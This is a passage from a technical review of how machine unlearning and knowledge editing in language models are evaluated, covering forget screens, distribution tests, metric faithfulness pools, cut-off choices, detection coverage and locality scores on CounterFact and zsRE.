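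The forget screen passed the audit, probably because it has no fixed threshold and general damage tends to affect both sets of facts it compares.

Yang and Yeung tested it again with question wordings that they had reserved for a single use. It rejected the injected model in 45 of 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. One false failure in 45 gives an estimated rate of 2.2%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 10% by the method described earlier. The first audit had two false failures, which gives a bound of about 13%.

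These bounds treat the 45 cells as independent, but the cells come from only nine base models. If the base model alone determined the result, the evidence would be one failure in nine, and the bound would be about 43%. The perfect record on the injected model also comes from an easy case, since that model has forgotten nothing. Tests that looked only at outputs accepted some models whose knowledge was merely suppressed.

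### When the threshold needs a retrained model

The screen assumes that a forgotten fact should be as hard to predict as one the model never learned. This assumption fails when the remaining data reveal the fact. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when evaluators can choose a good candidate without a retrained reference.

Let τ be the reference's prediction error on the forgotten facts. An adequate candidate should be close to the reference and have an error of at least τ on those facts. An evaluator without a reference sees the candidates' errors on the forgotten facts, their round-trip results, and the injected model's errors on facts it never learned. By the theorem, a rule based on these measurements can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if the measurements determine τ.

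If they do, the evaluator can calculate τ, discard every candidate with an error below τ, and choose the remaining one with the smallest round-trip divergence. The theorem assumes that this candidate is close to the reference.

To see why the readings must determine τ, suppose two companies have models that give identical readings. In one company's data, Robert Gill's date of birth appears only in the deleted record, but the other company also keeps a newsletter that mentions it, so its retrained model would still learn the date. Because the readings are identical, the rule picks the same candidate for both companies. The theorem assumes that no candidate is adequate in both cases, so the choice must be wrong in one. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which the paper calls strong. If the two values of τ were close, the same candidate might be good enough for both.

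This happens on TOFU. With Phi-1.5, a small model, the retrained reference had an error of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with about 8 on new questions that no model had trained on. A candidate that matched the reference would therefore appear to still know the forgotten authors. The screen excluded all 16 candidates under each of three seeds. The method abstains because the comparison level is wrong for these facts. Sample size is not the cause, since 40 forgotten facts and 40 comparison questions are far more than a rank test needs to be able to reject.

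The paper's explanation is that a model can infer TOFU's answers from the style of the remaining ones. But style may not explain the whole gap. If the new questions had the same form as TOFU's, their answers should also have become easier to predict. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the new questions, as it did with the books in BookMIA. New questions about other fictitious authors, in TOFU's format, would help separate the two explanations.

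Evaluators can estimate in advance whether they are in this situation. They need the reference's error on the forgotten facts minus the injected model's, which is close to zero when the remaining data imply the facts. Yang and Yeung estimated this difference without a reference by putting the supporting evidence for each fact into the base model's prompt and measuring its error. Across 25 controlled cases, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true differences. But their average error was 1.7 nats, larger than the median tolerance, so evaluators can use them as a warning but not to set the threshold.

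Where a reference is available, the check can be a simple minimum threshold. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a study of models that answer questions about images, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) interpret unlearning scores only if the memorisation gap between the original model and the reference is at least 0.15. Under their training procedure, MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of fictitious people, fell short with a gap of 0.13. Another benchmark, MMBench, had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions, so a random split left about half of the forget questions in the retained data as well, where a retrained model would learn them.

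A test can miss a deletion even when the example is known to have been removed. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to study the removal of single examples by retraining, and a membership test missed many of the removals. For 7.8% of the examples in one experiment, the test detected the deletion only when it used internal signals beyond those that feed the model's final classification. A test that requires a visible change would fail these deletions even though they were correct.

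They also prove a limit for tests that compute a weighted sum of shared features for each example. If each example's score may respond to the deletion of any other example at most ρ times as strongly as to its own deletion, the test needs at least n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²) features to cover n examples. For 100 examples and a ρ of 0.1, that is more than 50 features.

### Why requiring equality rejects valid retraining

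A stricter definition of unlearning requires the method to produce models with exactly the same distribution as models retrained without the deleted data. A relaxed version allows differences up to the same e^ε limit as in the materials study.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, examined both versions with two-sample tests, which are used to detect whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and removed the influence of ten images. For each procedure, they produced 5,000 models and divided them into ten groups of 500 to run each test ten times.

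They also included two controls that had never trained on the ten images. One was retrained for 5 passes through the data instead of 10, and the other with batches of 256 images instead of 128. The table shows how often the tests rejected each procedure. The first two columns are for the test based on the formal definition.

| Procedure | Equality required (ε = 0) | Small difference allowed (ε = 0.1) | Closer to original or to retrained? |
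|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning influential neurons | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining for half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |

When the test required equality, it rejected every approximate method, but it rejected both valid retrainings just as often. Two other tests gave the same result. A fourth usually did not reject, which the researchers attribute to its statistic performing poorly on the task. Allowing a difference of ε = 0.1 did not fix the problem, because the shorter retraining still failed every time, while training on random labels, a crude unlearning method, never failed.

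Ribero and colleagues argue that the flaw is in the definition. The tests correctly detected that the distributions differed, but they compared each procedure with only one retraining recipe. A model retrained without the deleted images but with a different batch size may produce different outputs, even though those images cannot have influenced it. They suggest that a better standard might be whether the unlearned models match those produced by any valid recipe, but how to test this in practice is an open problem.

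Equality standards, such as TOFU's forget quality, also become harder to meet as evaluators collect more data. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) passed the 0.05 threshold on the smallest forget set, with p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for two model sizes. It failed on a set five times as large, although unlearning the larger set was also harder.

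Some methods may be unable to satisfy the definition in general. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that use only gradients from the data to be forgotten. They proved that two linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders move apart exponentially under gradient ascent, because each step multiplies part of the difference between their weights by a facter greater than one. Once the mean squared difference between their predictions exceeds four times the tolerance, the two models cannot both be within tolerance of the same retrained model.

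In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, the accuracy lost on a mathematics test after unlearning varied by more than 20 points depending on the order of training. One objection is that each model should have its own reference, retrained in the same order, as in the study of invented facts, so that two models trained in different orders would not have to agree. This objection weakens the result for short unlearning runs, but if the difference between the two models keeps growing, at least one must eventually end up far from its own reference.

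One alternative is to report how much the distributions differ without setting a pass mark. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe a competition that used such a score and drew nearly 1,200 teams. As *When unlearning is free* (2025) explains, the organisers compared outputs from many retrained and many unlearned models on each forgotten example. They estimated ε from how well simple rules told the two groups apart, then adjusted the combined score for lost accuracy. The ranking of the leading methods was stable under several variations of the procedure. A ranking can show which method came closest to the reference, but whoever handles a deletion request must still decide whether that was close enough.

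Ribero and colleagues instead propose a three-sample test, shown in the last column of the table. It rejects a method only if it finds evidence that the method's models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. Both valid retrainings passed all ten repetitions, as did training on random labels. The other methods failed every time, but these were simplified versions, and the researchers do not present the result as a ranking.

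This test is much easier to pass, because a method can meet the standard after moving models only slightly more than halfway towards the reference. The null hypothesis is that the method succeeded, so with few models per group a method could pass merely because the test had too little statistical power to detect failure.

The verdict can also depend on how the evaluator measures distance. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retained data. Measured by accuracy on the forgotten and retained questions, 78% of these models were closer to the retrained reference than the original model was, but measured by internal signals, 94% were farther away.

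## How well tests separate models that hold the knowledge from models that do not

Khan and colleagues' two measures gave opposite results for many of the same models. Evaluators can find out which measure to trust by trying both on models already known to have or lack the knowledge.

Medical researchers evaluate a blood test by giving it to people who have the disease and people who don't, then checking how far the two sets of results overlap. To evaluate a forgetting test the same way, evaluators need a positive pool of models that learned the facts and a negative pool of many models that never did, rather than a single retrained reference.

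### The pools in OpenUnlearning

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models that hold the knowledge and 30 that do not, using Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. The models in the first group learned the facts from the original questions and answers, from reworded answers, or from biographies. The models in the second group all trained on the other 180 authors, some on nothing else, some also on the 400 questions with wrong answers, and some also on biographies of celebrities. A metric that responds to the format of the training data instead of the facts should therefore separate the two groups poorly.

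For each of the three kinds of data, the researchers used five learning rates and saved the model after 5 and after 10 passes through the data. Each pool therefore has 30 models from only 15 training runs, and the two checkpoints from one run are unlikely to be independent.

The researchers scored all 60 models with 12 metrics. For each metric, they calculated the probability that a random positive model scores higher than a random negative one (the AUC) and called it "faithfulness". A value of 1 means the two pools' scores do not overlap.

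A version of TOFU's truth ratio had the highest AUC, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word, reached 0.92. ROUGE, which counts the words a model's answer shares with the correct one, reached only 0.79, because a model that lacks the fact can still match the stock phrasing of an answer. The probability of a reworded answer had the lowest AUC, at 0.71.

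The ranking of the best metrics is uncertain. An AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 30 independent models per pool and about 0.06 with 15. Scoring the same models with every metric removes some of this noise from the comparisons, but a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is still weak evidence that one metric is better than another.

### Whether a low score lasts

A metric can separate the pools and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore checked whether low scores stayed low after two interventions on about 400 models from eight unlearning methods.

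Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, here 4 bits. It adds no information about the forgotten authors, so a rise in the score suggests that the metric had missed knowledge the model still held. The robustness value is the score before quantization divided by the score after it, capped at 1.

For relearning, the researchers trained each unlearned model on the forgotten questions for one pass and compared its gain with that of a reference model retrained without the forgotten facts. They reasoned that a model that relearns faster than the reference probably still had some of those facts. If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the robustness value is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

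Extraction strength scored 0.95 on quantization and 0.68 on relearning. The truth ratio scored 0.92 and 0.43, and a membership test based on loss scored 0.48 and 0.57. Extraction strength ranked first overall when the researchers combined these scores with faithfulness. They also tried reading the answers from an intermediate layer, but nearly every metric scored close to 1, so they left that check out of the ranking.

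The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general performance. For each metric, they also excluded any model that the metric still classified as knowing the facts, so these robustness values don't all describe the same models.

### Where later studies agree

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the evaluation with 20 metrics, including one of their own. They again used 30 models per pool to test faithfulness and 150 unlearned models to test robustness.

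The Unlearning Depth Score tests whether a forgotten fact is still present in a model's internal activations. For each fact, the evaluator copies one layer's activations from the retrained model into the original model and measures how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops, then repeats this with the unlearned model's activations. The two drops should be about equal if unlearning removed the fact. If the fact is still there, the original model can recover it from the copied activations, and the second drop is small.

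In one example, copying layer 13 from the retrained model caused a drop of 1.299, while copying it from the unlearned model caused a drop of 0.299. The ratio is 0.23, so most of the information was still present in that layer. The score averages these ratios over layers, giving more weight to layers where copying from the retrained model caused a larger drop, and then averages over facts. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge reduced to the retrained model's level.

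The score had the highest AUC of the 20 metrics, at 0.971, and the highest overall result. Lee and colleagues designed it themselves, and it uses a retrained model for comparison, an advantage most of the other metrics lack. That advantage can't fully explain the high AUC, because two other metrics that compare internal properties with the retrained model reached AUCs of only 0.648 and 0.712.

The later study also changed the robustness formulas to penalise falls as well as rises in a metric's score, since quantization can garble a model's answers and lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge. A score that doubles after quantization gets a robustness value of 0.67 under the new formulas, compared with 0.5 under the old ones, so robustness values from the two studies are not comparable. The truth ratio had tied for third overall among the original 12 metrics but came ninth among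 the same 12 in the later study, mainly because its relearning value was only 0.234.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also reads images, using the fictitious people in MLLMU-Bench. The table compares the AUCs of the seven metrics that all three studies tested. Min-K scores a text by its least likely words, Min-K++ standardises those scores, and ZLib adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses.

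| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Membership test, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Membership test, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Membership test, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

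The two text studies rank the 12 metrics they share in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 between their AUCs. But they used the same benchmark, model size and pool design, so this agreement is closer to a repeat measurement than to independent confirmation.

The metrics ranked differently on the image-reading model. For the seven shared metrics, the rank correlation between its results and OpenUnlearning's is about −0.3, which is too weak to show a relationship with so few metrics. Answer probability and ROUGE moved from the bottom half to the top half, and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best overall result. Min-K++ was the weakest of the four membership tests in both sets of results, which was the only consistent finding.

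Chen and colleagues also found metrics that were robust but barely separated the pools. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy, for example, had a robustness of 0.986 but an AUC of 0.626. A score that hardly depends on whether a model knows the facts is unlikely to change much when the model relearns them, so high robustness is weak evidence of a good metric unless the AUC is also high.

### Two ways to choose a cut-off

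AUC describes how well a metric ranks models, but a pass or fail verdict needs a cut-off. OpenUnlearning and its successors use the cut-off that classifies the most pool models correctly. An admissibility rule instead sets a maximum false failure rate and uses the cut-off that detects the most positive models within that limit.

The two rules can give very different tests. Suppose 30 positive and 30 negative models take a forgetting test. A higher score means more knowledge, and a model fails if its score reaches the cut-off.

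| Cut-off | Negative models that fail | Positive models that pass | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The accuracy rule gives a threshold of 0.4, which classifies 54 of the 60 models correctly. At that threshold, the test detects 97% of the positive models but fails 17% of the negative ones. A rule that allows at most 5% false failures gives a threshold of 0.6, which fails 3% of the negative models but detects only 63% of the positive ones.

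With pools of equal size, maximising accuracy weights the two errors equally. However, the evaluator chooses the pool sizes, which need not reflect how often unlearning fails in practice. If there were 300 negative models with the same distribution of scores, the accuracy rule's cut-off would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, because each step up would remove more false failures than it added missed positives, while the admissibility rule's cut-off would stay at 0.6.

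An evaluator could also require the test to detect at least 80% of the positive models. No cut-off in the table meets both requirements, so the evaluator would have to declare the test inadmissible.

Thirty models are also too few to confirm a 5% limit. At a cut-off of 0.6, one failure in 30 leaves an upper bound of about 15% on the true rate. At 0.7, no negative models fail, but the bound is still 9.5%, or 18% if the 30 checkpoints count as only 15 independent runs. Choosing the cut-off on the same models used to measure the error rate makes that rate look lower than it is, so evaluators should use a separate set of models for each step.

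Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 on their depth score as a reference threshold for calling a model erased. They call this boundary "AUC-optimal", but AUC does not depend on a cut-off. The framework they follow uses the most accurate cut-off, so the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false failure rate.

A model could also exceed 0.77 while still knowing many of the facts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10%, 50% or all of the forgotten questions scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, respectively. (The last score is 1 by construction, because that model was the reference.) If the score keeps rising in proportion to the share of questions never seen, a model that still knew a fifth of the answers (80 of 400) would score about 0.8, and its knowledge would count as erased.

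### Whether the pools resemble unlearned models

A metric that separates the two pools perfectly could still misjudge unlearned models, because none of the pool models has been through unlearning. The positive models learned the facts normally, and the negative models never saw them. An unlearning method may instead produce a model that refuses to answer, knows only some of the facts, or has lost much of its general ability.

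As with the earlier membership tests, a badly damaged model can easily pass a test with a single cut-off. On a forgetting scale where higher values mean less knowledge, the retrained reference in OpenUnlearning scored 0.31, while a method that raises the loss on the forgotten data scored 0.97. In the image study, gradient ascent was the most robust of the ten methods, but its general performance was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the retrained reference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have appeared robust partly because it could hardly answer anything. The depth score can't detect overshooting either, since it stops at 1.

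Dorna and colleagues partly answer this concern. They excluded badly damaged models because nobody would use them, and drew the rest from eight methods so that the sample would resemble what practitioners choose. But these choices apply only to the robustness checks. The AUCs and cut-offs still come from the clean pools, and nobody has independently established how much the unlearned models remember. The researchers acknowledge that their setup may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning, and say that harder test models will be needed as metrics improve.

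The logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate signals directly into words, had an AUC of 0.927 on the pools, compared with 0.971 for the depth score. The two differed much more in one case from Lee and colleagues. For a fact from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" answers, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and the depth score gave 0.209. They attribute this to a shift during unlearning that put the internal signals into a form the original model's later layers could decode but the lens couldn't. The pools contain no models with such a shift, so they can't show how often one makes a metric inaccurate.

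### Deletions that a test cannot detect

A better cut-off helps only if the scores contain enough information to tell the models apart. Luo and colleagues measured how well scores do this, using small models that generate pairs of a colour and a shape, such as a red circle. For each pair, they retrained a model without it, so they knew the deletion was real.

Coverage is the share of targets whose deletion an evaluator can detect reliably. A target is covered if the evaluator reports its deletion in at least 90% of trials when it has been deleted, and in at most 5% of trials when any other single target has been deleted instead. In the terms used here, that means at most 10% false failures for each target and at least 95% sensitivity against every alternative. Unlike an AUC, which averages over easy and hard comparisons, this criterion requires the evaluator to succeed on the hardest comparison.

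The 16 colours and 16 shapes make 256 pairs. The evaluator drew 1,020 outputs from each retrained model, and the researchers compared ways of counting them. Counting pairs covered all 256 targets, while counting colours and shapes separately in the same outputs covered none, even with four different scoring rules.

The expected counts explain the difference. After the red circle is deleted, the 1,020 outputs are spread over 255 pairs, so each remaining pair should appear about four times and the red circle almost never. The probability that a remaining pair fails to appear is about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which matches the measured average rate of false reports. Red things should appear about 60 times, compared with 64 for every other colour, but such a count varies by 7 or 8 by chance. Deleting a red triangle instead would lower the count of red things by the same amount.

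Moving the cut-off can't make the separate counts work, because reducing missed deletions increases false reports, and vice versa. Using more outputs could eventually make them work, since only the deleted pair has both a rarer colour and a rarer shape. By a rough calculation, that would take about 40,000 outputs instead of 1,020.

The number of independent features is another limit. The separate counts provide 30, so the bound described earlier implies that, for any set of linear scores (weighted sums of the counts), at least one target's score must respond to another target's deletion at least 17.2% as strongly as to its own. In the experiment, the largest such response averaged 77.5%, compared with 0.4% for pair counts. Calculating combinations of colour and shape from the totals did not help, because adding up colours and shapes separately loses the information about which ones occurred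 together. Calculating the combinations for each output before adding up covered every target.

A bad decision rule can also reduce coverage to zero, but a better rule can fix this. With 8,192 outputs, a rule based on how often each pair appeared detected every deletion but covered no targets, because for each target at least one other deletion caused too many false reports. A rule based only on whether the pair was absent covered all 256 targets using the same counts.

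Luo and colleagues applied the pair counts to approximate unlearning methods. Two of these methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, nearly eliminated the requested pair but distorted the rest of the distribution. The evaluator detected every requested deletion, but it also falsely detected each target's deletion in more than 5% of the trials for at least one other request. Both methods therefore had 100% detection and zero coverage. Positive and negative pools of undamaged models would not have revealed this problem.

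Partial deletions are even harder to distinguish. If the request is to delete records 1 and 2, a test might respond strongly when both are gone and weakly when records 3 and 4 are gone, but also respond when only record 1 is gone. Luo and colleagues looked for linear scores whose response to any wrong deletion was at most 25% of the response to the right one. Such scores existed for all 120 possible requests when the 91 wrong deletions left both requested records in place, but for none when 28 of the 91 removed one of the two. Evaluators who check a test only on models that hold all the requested records or none of them could therefore admit a test that responds to partial deletions as if they were complete.

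## Locality tests in model editing and the unedited baseline

A locality test can use the unedited model as its reference for a correct result, so it doesn't require the retrained model that a forgetting test needs. Common locality tests nevertheless compare the edited model's answers with those in a dataset, which the unedited model may never have given.

### How CounterFact and zsRE score side effects

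CounterFact and zsRE are two widely used editing datasets. CounterFact supplies false facts to insert, and zsRE supplies ordinary questions with short answers.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the CounterFact test with an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, "Where does Mike work?" is a neighbouring prompt, and the edited model passes it if

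P(Illinois Institute of Technology | prompt) > P(Massachusetts Institute of Technology | prompt)

The score, called "candidate comparison" here, is the share of neighbouring prompts that pass. Evaluators also have to choose between averaging and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, because the choice can change which answer scores higher when one is longer.

A zsRE prompt is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the answer "Hugo Weaving". There is no false alternative to compare, so the usual score is token accuracy. The evaluator feeds the model the question together with the correct answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_m, the score is

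(1/m) × the number of positions t at which y_t is the model's top prediction after the question and y₁, …, y_(t−1)

This procedure, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens even if it would have produced different ones. Exact match, a stricter score, requires the whole answer to be right.

All these scores measure whether the edited model is still correct, whereas an agreement score measures whether it is unchanged. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the same positions but compares the edited model's top prediction with the original model's. The score therefore rises when the edited model repeats an old mistake and falls when it corrects one.

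*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its negative ripple rate is the share of facts that should have stayed the same but that the original model got right and the edited model gets wrong. The rate averaged 65% across five editing methods on GPT-J. If the original model knew only 70% of the facts, the rate can't exceed 70%.

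### Scoring the unedited model first

Liu and colleagues scored three models before any edit, using a variant of CounterFact called Multi-CounterFact. The table gives the results in percent.

| Score | Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate comparison | CounterFact | 89.3 | 85.8 | 77.8 |
| Exact match | CounterFact | 21.3 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Token accuracy | zsRE | 38.5 | 38.6 | 24.9 |
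| Exact match | zsRE | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agreement with the unedited model | Either | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, a common editing method, Llama scored 87.7 on candidate comparison. The unedited model already failed 10.7% of the prompts, so the net loss was 1.6 points. Without this baseline, a reader might conclude that the edits had damaged 12% of the neighbouring facts. Models with similar scores after editing can also have lost different amounts. Edited with MEMIT, GPT2-XL scored 73.3 and Qwen 73.8, but GPT2-XL had lost 4.5 points and Qwen 12.

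On zsRE, the same method raised Llama's token accuracy from 38.5 to 43.4, which is not evidence of good locality. The 2,000 edits with short answers may have raised accuracy by teaching the model the dataset's answer style.

The unedited baseline has to use the same prompts as the edited model. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang et al., 2024), a survey of the side effects of model editing, reports that GPT-J edited with MEMIT scored 86.8 on other attributes of the edited subject, but only 60.5 when evaluators put the edited fact in front of an unrelated question. That extra text could distract an unedited model too, but the survey doesn't give the unedited model's score with the same text in front.

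Agreement scores avoid the problem of a low baseline, but they don't show how much disagreement is due to noise. With greedy decoding, a fixed model agrees with itself almost completely, so the noise floor has to be measured on controls whose weights have changed, such as null refits or the random edits described in the next section.

Jeong and colleagues made the same 3,000 edits with three random seeds, which changed the order of the training batches. Their method's agreement score was 46.5 ± 2.0 on CounterFact and 86.4 ± 0.3 on zsRE. These figures roughly estimate how reproducible the method is, but they don't show what a harmless change would score.

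Agreement and correctness scores are not interchangeable either. AlphaEdit, another editing method, scored 87.2 on CounterFact with Llama when Liu and colleagues used candidate comparison, and 15.8 when Jeong and colleagues measured agreement. The studies also differed in the number of edits and how the edits were grouped, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

### Three faults in correctness scores

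Liu and colleagues find three faults in scores based on a dataset's answers. One is the assumption that each prompt has a single correct answer and that the model already gives it. They had another language model judge 2,000 of unedited Llama's answers on each dataset. Only 33% agreed in meaning with the reference answer on zsRE, and 51% on CounterFact. Exact match accepted only 35.7% of these on CounterFact and, as mentioned earlier, 0.5% on zsRE.

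A model can also score well without using the question. After the token "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. On zsRE, Llama's token accuracy was 40.6% when its own answer agreed with the dataset and still 37.6% when it didn't. On CounterFact, it preferred the correct candidate in 81.2% of the cases where its own answer was different.

The zsRE figures imply that token accuracy has very little room to fall. If an edit destroyed everything Llama knew on this test, and the third of the questions it had known then scored like the unknown ones, the score on that third would drop by 3 points and the overall score by only about 1 point. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it suggests that the test could miss a complete loss of knowledge.

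The third fault is that pass-or-fail scoring hides gradual change. Invented numbers for the earlier Louvre example show how much can change while the model still passes the candidate comparison.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 80% | 60% |
| France | 15% | 15% |
| Rome | 5% | 25% |

### Measuring the change directly

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the two models' predictions for the token that follows the question, without any reference answer. One measure is the KL divergence from the original distribution p to the edited distribution q:

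KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every token v

In the Louvre example, this is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.15 nats. France contributes nothing because its probability did not change.

The other measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable tokens that remain in the top k after the edit. In the example, the top-1 overlap is 100% because Paris stays first, and the top-2 overlap is 50% because Rome replaces France in second place. Unlike KL divergence, overlap is a percentage, and evaluators can adjust its strictness by changing k.

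To compare the old and new scores, the researchers varied how strongly MEMIT protects unrelated knowledge. MEMIT chooses a weight change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k_i − m_i‖² + λ Σ ‖Δk_j‖²

W is the set of weights to edit, k_i is the internal signal for an edited fact, and m_i is the output that would produce the new answer. The signals k_j come from unrelated text. The second sum penalises any effect on them, so a larger λ protects them more. λ is usually 15,000.

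| λ (Llama-3-8B) | CounterFact: candidate comparison | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

As protection weakened, overlap fell steadily and KL divergence rose steadily on both datasets, with KL divergence reaching 0.55 on CounterFact and 1.03 on zsRE. Candidate comparison changed by less than 3 points. Token accuracy tended to rise when it should have fallen, and every edited model scored higher than the unedited one. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between token accuracy and protection, but this is an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the relationship.

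The case against candidate comparison is weaker. It ranked the Llama settings almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. On Qwen it ranked them perfectly, and its score fell from 85.8 to 68.5. Liu and colleagues compare the ranges of the scores without dividing them by noise, but a small range is a problem only if the noise is large. If the test had 2,000 prompts and 10% of the answers flipped, the paired standard error would be 0.7 points, and Llama's drop from 89.3 to 87.1 would be about three standard errors.

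The new measures match λ closely partly by construction, because the penalty limits changes in internal signals, and KL divergence and overlap measure changes in the output those signals produce. The experiment shows that the measures detect change, but not that the change matters to a user. For example, an edited model that opens its answer with the actor's name instead of "The" has a different top token but the same knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the first predicted token does not represent a whole answer, and that the strength of protection does not fully determine locality.

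In a comparison of ten editing methods on Llama, AdaEdit had the highest token accuracy on zsRE, 48.0, which is 9 points above the unedited model. But it left the top token unchanged on only 13.8% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. This overlap with the unedited model has to be read alongside edit success, since a method that changes nothing scores 100%. WISE had an overlap of 97.7% on CounterFact, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

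Liu and colleagues argue that methods should rank similarly for locality on both datasets. For top-1 overlap, the rank correlation between the datasets was 0.97 on Llama but only 0.47 on GPT2-XL. For the usual correctness scores, it was −0.09 and 0.11. That comparison is not quite fair, because the score was candidate comparison on one dataset and token accuracy on the other. But even for exact match, which is the same score on both, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.10.

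Small differences between methods are not reliable on either kind of score. In two of the paper's experiments on Llama and zsRE, apparently with the same settings, MEMIT's top-1 overlap was 43.6% and 46.0%. Three other methods scored between 44.1% and 46.6%, a range about as wide as the gap between the two MEMIT scores.

### What counts as zero effect

An unedited model compared with itself has a KL divergence of 0 and an overlap of 100%, so any change to the model can only raise the divergence or lower the overlap. In an accuracy score, chance gains and losses can cancel across questions, but in these measures small disturbances accumulate. With enough precision, a test of whether KL divergence differs from 0 would therefore reject every edited model.

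A locality test should treat an effect as zero if it falls within the range that control models with harmless weight changes produce. An evaluator could measure KL divergence on 19 such controls and flag an edited model whose divergence exceeds all of them, which gives the 5% test described earlier. To claim that an edit is harmless, the evaluator also needs a tolerance that they can justify by what users would notice.

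Neither limit can be taken from another study. With the strongest protection Liu and colleagues tried, top-1 overlap on zsRE was 99.4% for GPT2-XL, 82.6% for Llama and 49.5% for Qwen. These figures come from real edits, not controls, but they show how differently models respond to the same nominal setting.

The result of a locality test also depends on where in the text evaluators measure divergence. Jeong and colleagues calculated KL divergence on unrelated CounterFact prompts, both within the prompt and at the answer. After 3,000 edits to Llama, their method had a divergence of 0.135 within the prompt and 1.126 at the answer. LocFT-BF, a similar method without their safeguards, had divergences of 2.5 and 10.1. With a tolerance of 0.5, their method would pass within the prompt but fail at the answer.

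### Editing a fact and then editing it back

A single edit is supposed to change the probabilities for the edited question, so the original model is no longer a correct reference for all of them. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the Round-Edit test to avoid this problem. The evaluator changes a fact and then edits it back to the original answer, after which the model should match or outperform the original.

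The test is most useful for questions with several correct answers. Suppose a model gives German, French and Italian as official languages of Switzerland. An evaluator edits the model to replace German with Japanese, then restores German. A check of the restored answer would pass even if the model now gave almost all its probability to German and little to the other two.

Hsueh and colleagues collected results for GPT-J and ran the test on two more methods. Their distortion score compares the model's probabilities for the correct answers before and after the round trip, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. The ignore rate measures how far the model neglects the other correct answers.

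| Method | Success | Distortion | Ignore rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 16.1 | 97.5 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 13.5 | 72.0 |
| SERAC | 50.1 | 3.8 | 99.6 |

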